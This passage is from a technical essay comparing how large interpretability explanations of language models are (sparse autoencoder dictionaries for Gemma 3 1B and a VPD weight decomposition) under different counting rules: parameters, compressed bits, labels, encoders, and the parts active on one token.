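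A more direct approach is to compress the model until it gets worse. Google distributes versions of Gemma 3 with about 4 bits per weight, after extra training to reduce the harm from rounding. At that precision, the 678 million weights take 2.7 billion bits instead of 10.8 billion. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, saves less than it seems to, because one also has to record which weights remain. Keeping half of the weights at 4 bits each takes 2 bits per original weight for the values and up to 1 more for the positions.

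There may be a way to predict how far a given model can shrink. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compares the compressibility of Pythia models with their local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set. In the underlying theory, the share of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. Picking out one such setting then takes about

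$$\lambda \log_2 (1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. If many weights can change without raising the loss, $\lambda$ is small and the model needs few bits. In the experiments, estimates of $\lambda$ closely tracked how well the models compressed, in some cases linearly.

The theoretical limit on computation is also a limit on bits, so, as Adler and Shavit point out, it restricts quantisation, pruning and distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one). With 16 useful bits per weight, one MLP in Gemma 3 1B could compute at most 9.8 million freely chosen ANDs. With 3.6 bits, the limit falls to 2.2 million, and with 0.78 bits to 480,000, less than half the number of latents in the widest dictionary. The dictionary could still be right, since its latents can come from fourteen layers, but the margin would be much thinner than at 16 bits.

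### Whether dictionaries shrink as well

Compressing the model but leaving the dictionary at full size would be unfair. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) provides the most direct test of smaller dictionaries. In an expander autoencoder, only a few coordinates of each latent's direction can be nonzero. A random generator picks their positions before training, and the encoder reuses the decoder's weights.

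For Qwen2.5-3B, whose stream has 2,048 dimensions, a dictionary of 16,384 latents normally needs 33.6 million decoder values. With seven nonzero coordinates per latent, it needs 114,688, which is 293 times fewer. Setting the activation to zero lowers the model's performance, and Mendoza-Smith measured accuracy as the share of that loss a reconstruction recovers. The sparse dictionary recovered 82.8%, which is 84% of the 98.3% that the ordinary one recovered.

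The small dictionary left 17.2% of the loss unrestored, about ten times the ordinary dictionary's 1.7%. If zeroing the activation raised the loss by 8 nats, the ordinary dictionary would add 0.14 nats and the small one about 1.4. At layer 12 of Llama-3.2-1B, the small dictionary kept only 63% of the ordinary one's score. In a test on Pythia-70M, two judge models also rated latents with seven coordinates as less coherent, at 2.83 out of 5 compared with 3.59.

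Less drastic pruning works much better. In the Pythia model, Mendoza-Smith took an ordinary trained dictionary, kept the 200 largest of each latent's 512 coordinates and retrained it. The pruned dictionary restored 93.4% of the lost performance, compared with 94.7% before pruning. An existing dictionary can lose about 60% of its decoder values with little harm, at least in a very small model.

A control experiment shows why a fair comparison can't rest on size and accuracy alone. Mendoza-Smith compared 16,384 latents of 30 coordinates each with an ordinary dictionary of 240 latents, which has the same number of decoder values. The ordinary dictionary was slightly more accurate on Qwen (90.6% compared with 89.4%) and clearly more accurate on Llama (76.7% compared with 70.7%). But 64 of its 240 latents, more than a quarter, are active for every token, so it hardly gives a sparse description.

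One can also remove whole latents. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) found that the importance of latents follows a power law, so a few matter a great deal and most matter little. Ordinary dictionaries cut down this way were more interpretable than nested Matryoshka dictionaries, but less accurate.

The remaining numbers could probably be less precise too. Bushnaq and colleagues show that a part needs fewer bits if it matters on fewer tokens, because its rounding errors do harm less often. If the harm grows with the square of the error, a part that matters a quarter as often needs one fewer bit per number. The average latent in the widest Gemma dictionary is active on about one token in 21,000, so by the same argument it could use 7 fewer bits per number than a latent that is always active. This is an estimate, since their argument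 is about parts of weight matrices and they did not test it by rounding a dictionary.

### What the reader already has

A researcher who has the model doesn't need to be sent anything they can compute from it. If a size comparison counts only what must be sent, the virtual weights between two dictionaries add nothing for someone who has the dictionaries, and a dictionary adds only its training recipe, a random seed and perhaps the training text.

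A size comparison that excludes everything a reader could derive by repeating the training would exclude almost any explanation, however much computation the training takes. A practical compromise is to state a computing limit and count everything the reader can't derive within it. With a limit of a few minutes, the comparison would exclude the virtual weights between a small number of latents but count the whole dictionary.

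An outside auditor may not have the model's weights. The Gemma dictionary can't predict tokens without the model, so the size count for that auditor must include both, which necessarily makes the explanation larger than the weights. VPD does better without the original weights because its parts are themselves weights. All 38,912 subcomponents together, without the remainder, recover 82% of the training compute, but they contain 121 million numbers, 4.3 times as many as the weights they replace.

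### Labels and the rule for choosing parts

People read short descriptions of features rather than directions in a thousand dimensions. The usual size counts omit these descriptions. Ayonrinde and colleagues define an explanation as something that is typically a statement in natural language, but they treat the latents' strengths and directions as the explanation. They note that putting these into words is an additional step.

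For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues used a Gemini model to label each of the 10,000 most active subcomponents. The model read up to 30 example passages of 41 tokens each, along with statistics on the tokens involved, and wrote an eight-word label. If each word comes from a list of 4,096, a label takes 96 bits. At 16 bits per number, even the smallest subcomponent takes 24,576 bits, so a label adds less than half a percent to its size.

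A larger dictionary's labels take much longer to read. The VPD labels total 80,000 words, which take a little over five hours to read at 250 words a minute. Labels of the same length for the widest Gemma dictionary would total 8.4 million words, or 14 weeks of full-time reading.

Eight words may also be too few for an accurate label. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the labels for two attention subcomponents left out that these subcomponents respond mainly to the tokens right after the start of a text. A fair count would include the words needed to correct such mistakes. It would also depend on the reader, since a label that mentions LaTeX needs more words for people who don't know what LaTeX is.

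The explanation also needs a rule for deciding which parts are active on a new input. The two-part code for sparse autoencoders leaves out the encoder. This makes sense for a record of old activations, but a reader who wants to explain a new sentence needs the encoder or a replacement for it.

A short program called matching pursuit can sometimes replace the trained encoder. It starts with the whole activation, picks the latent that best matches what is still unexplained, readjusts the strengths of all the latents picked so far, and repeats. On the smallest Qwen dictionary, it raised the restored performance from 82.8% to 90.1%. It needs no encoder weights, but it processed only 13,000 tokens a second, compared with 1.8 million for the trained encoder.

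For VPD, the rule is a network of 539 million parameters. Its designers probably wouldn't count it as part of the explanation. They also say they haven't investigated its depth much, so a smaller network might be enough. To study single predictions, they searched for the importance values directly, using 2,000 to 4,000 optimisation steps for each prompt. This suggests that someone willing to run that search for every prompt could do without the network. But the total should include the network's parameters for anyone who wants to apply the decomposition to a lot of text.

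### The whole explanation and the part for one token

Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents using a formula based on two kinds of hypothetical recipient. One receives the full list of parts once, and afterwards only the names of those active on each token. The other wants to understand a single token and has no list, so the message has to contain the active parts themselves.

Naming 205 of VPD's 9,972 subcomponents takes about 1,400 bits, while sending their contents at 16 bits per number takes 5 to 13 million. The smaller figure leaves out the bits needed to send the full list of subcomponents once, as does the simplest formula for sparse autoencoders.

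The number of active features and the total number in the dictionary are useful for different purposes. Someone investigating one bad answer has to examine only the features active for that answer, while someone who wants to show that a model has no mechanism for deception has to go through the whole dictionary.

### Two explanations under each measure

The table applies these choices to the widest Gemma 3 1B dictionary and to VPD. "Rule" means the encoder for the dictionary and the importance network for VPD.

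| What is counted | Gemma 3 1B dictionary | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, including the rule | 2.4 billion (3.6× the weights) | 558–576 million (20×) |
| Parameters, without the rule | 1.2 billion (1.8×) | 19–37 million (0.7–1.3×) |
| The same, against a smaller model of equal loss (estimate) | 5.6× | 1.3–3.8× |
| Bits, with both sides compressed, without a separate rule (estimate) | 3.1 billion (1.1×) | 75–150 million (0.7–1.3×) |
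| Bits for a reader who has the model and can repeat the training (estimate) | 100 million for labels, plus the recipe | 1 million for labels, plus the recipe |
| Numbers in the parts active on one token, without the rule | 58,000 (0.02%) | 0.3–0.8 million (1–3%) |

The estimates rest on assumptions that could easily be wrong:

- The third row uses the square-root rule and gives the Gemma dictionary the accuracy of GPT-4's.
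- The fourth row stores every number at 4 bits. It also assumes that the Gemma dictionary could be pruned as far as the Pythia one with little harm, and includes the bits for the positions of the remaining coordinates. Nobody has tested this on a dictionary with a million latents.
- The fifth row assumes eight-word labels for every latent.

The last row compares the dictionary with 376 million weights instead of 678 million, because the model uses only one row of its token table for each token.

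The dictionary is larger than the weights in the first three rows, about equal in the fourth and far smaller in the last two. VPD is about the same size as its weights in the second and fourth rows, but 20 times larger once the importance network counts. The choice even changes which explanation is larger relative to its model. VPD is larger if one includes the rule or looks only at a single token, and the dictionary is larger if one counts the whole list of parts without the rule. (The single-token row favours the dictionary, because it describes one point in the model while VPD covers every layer.)

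None of these measures covers how the parts combine. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short list of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that nobody has a principled, general way to measure how simple a part's computation is. Two explanations could be the same size by all of these measures, yet one could be much harder to follow because its parts interact in more complicated ways.
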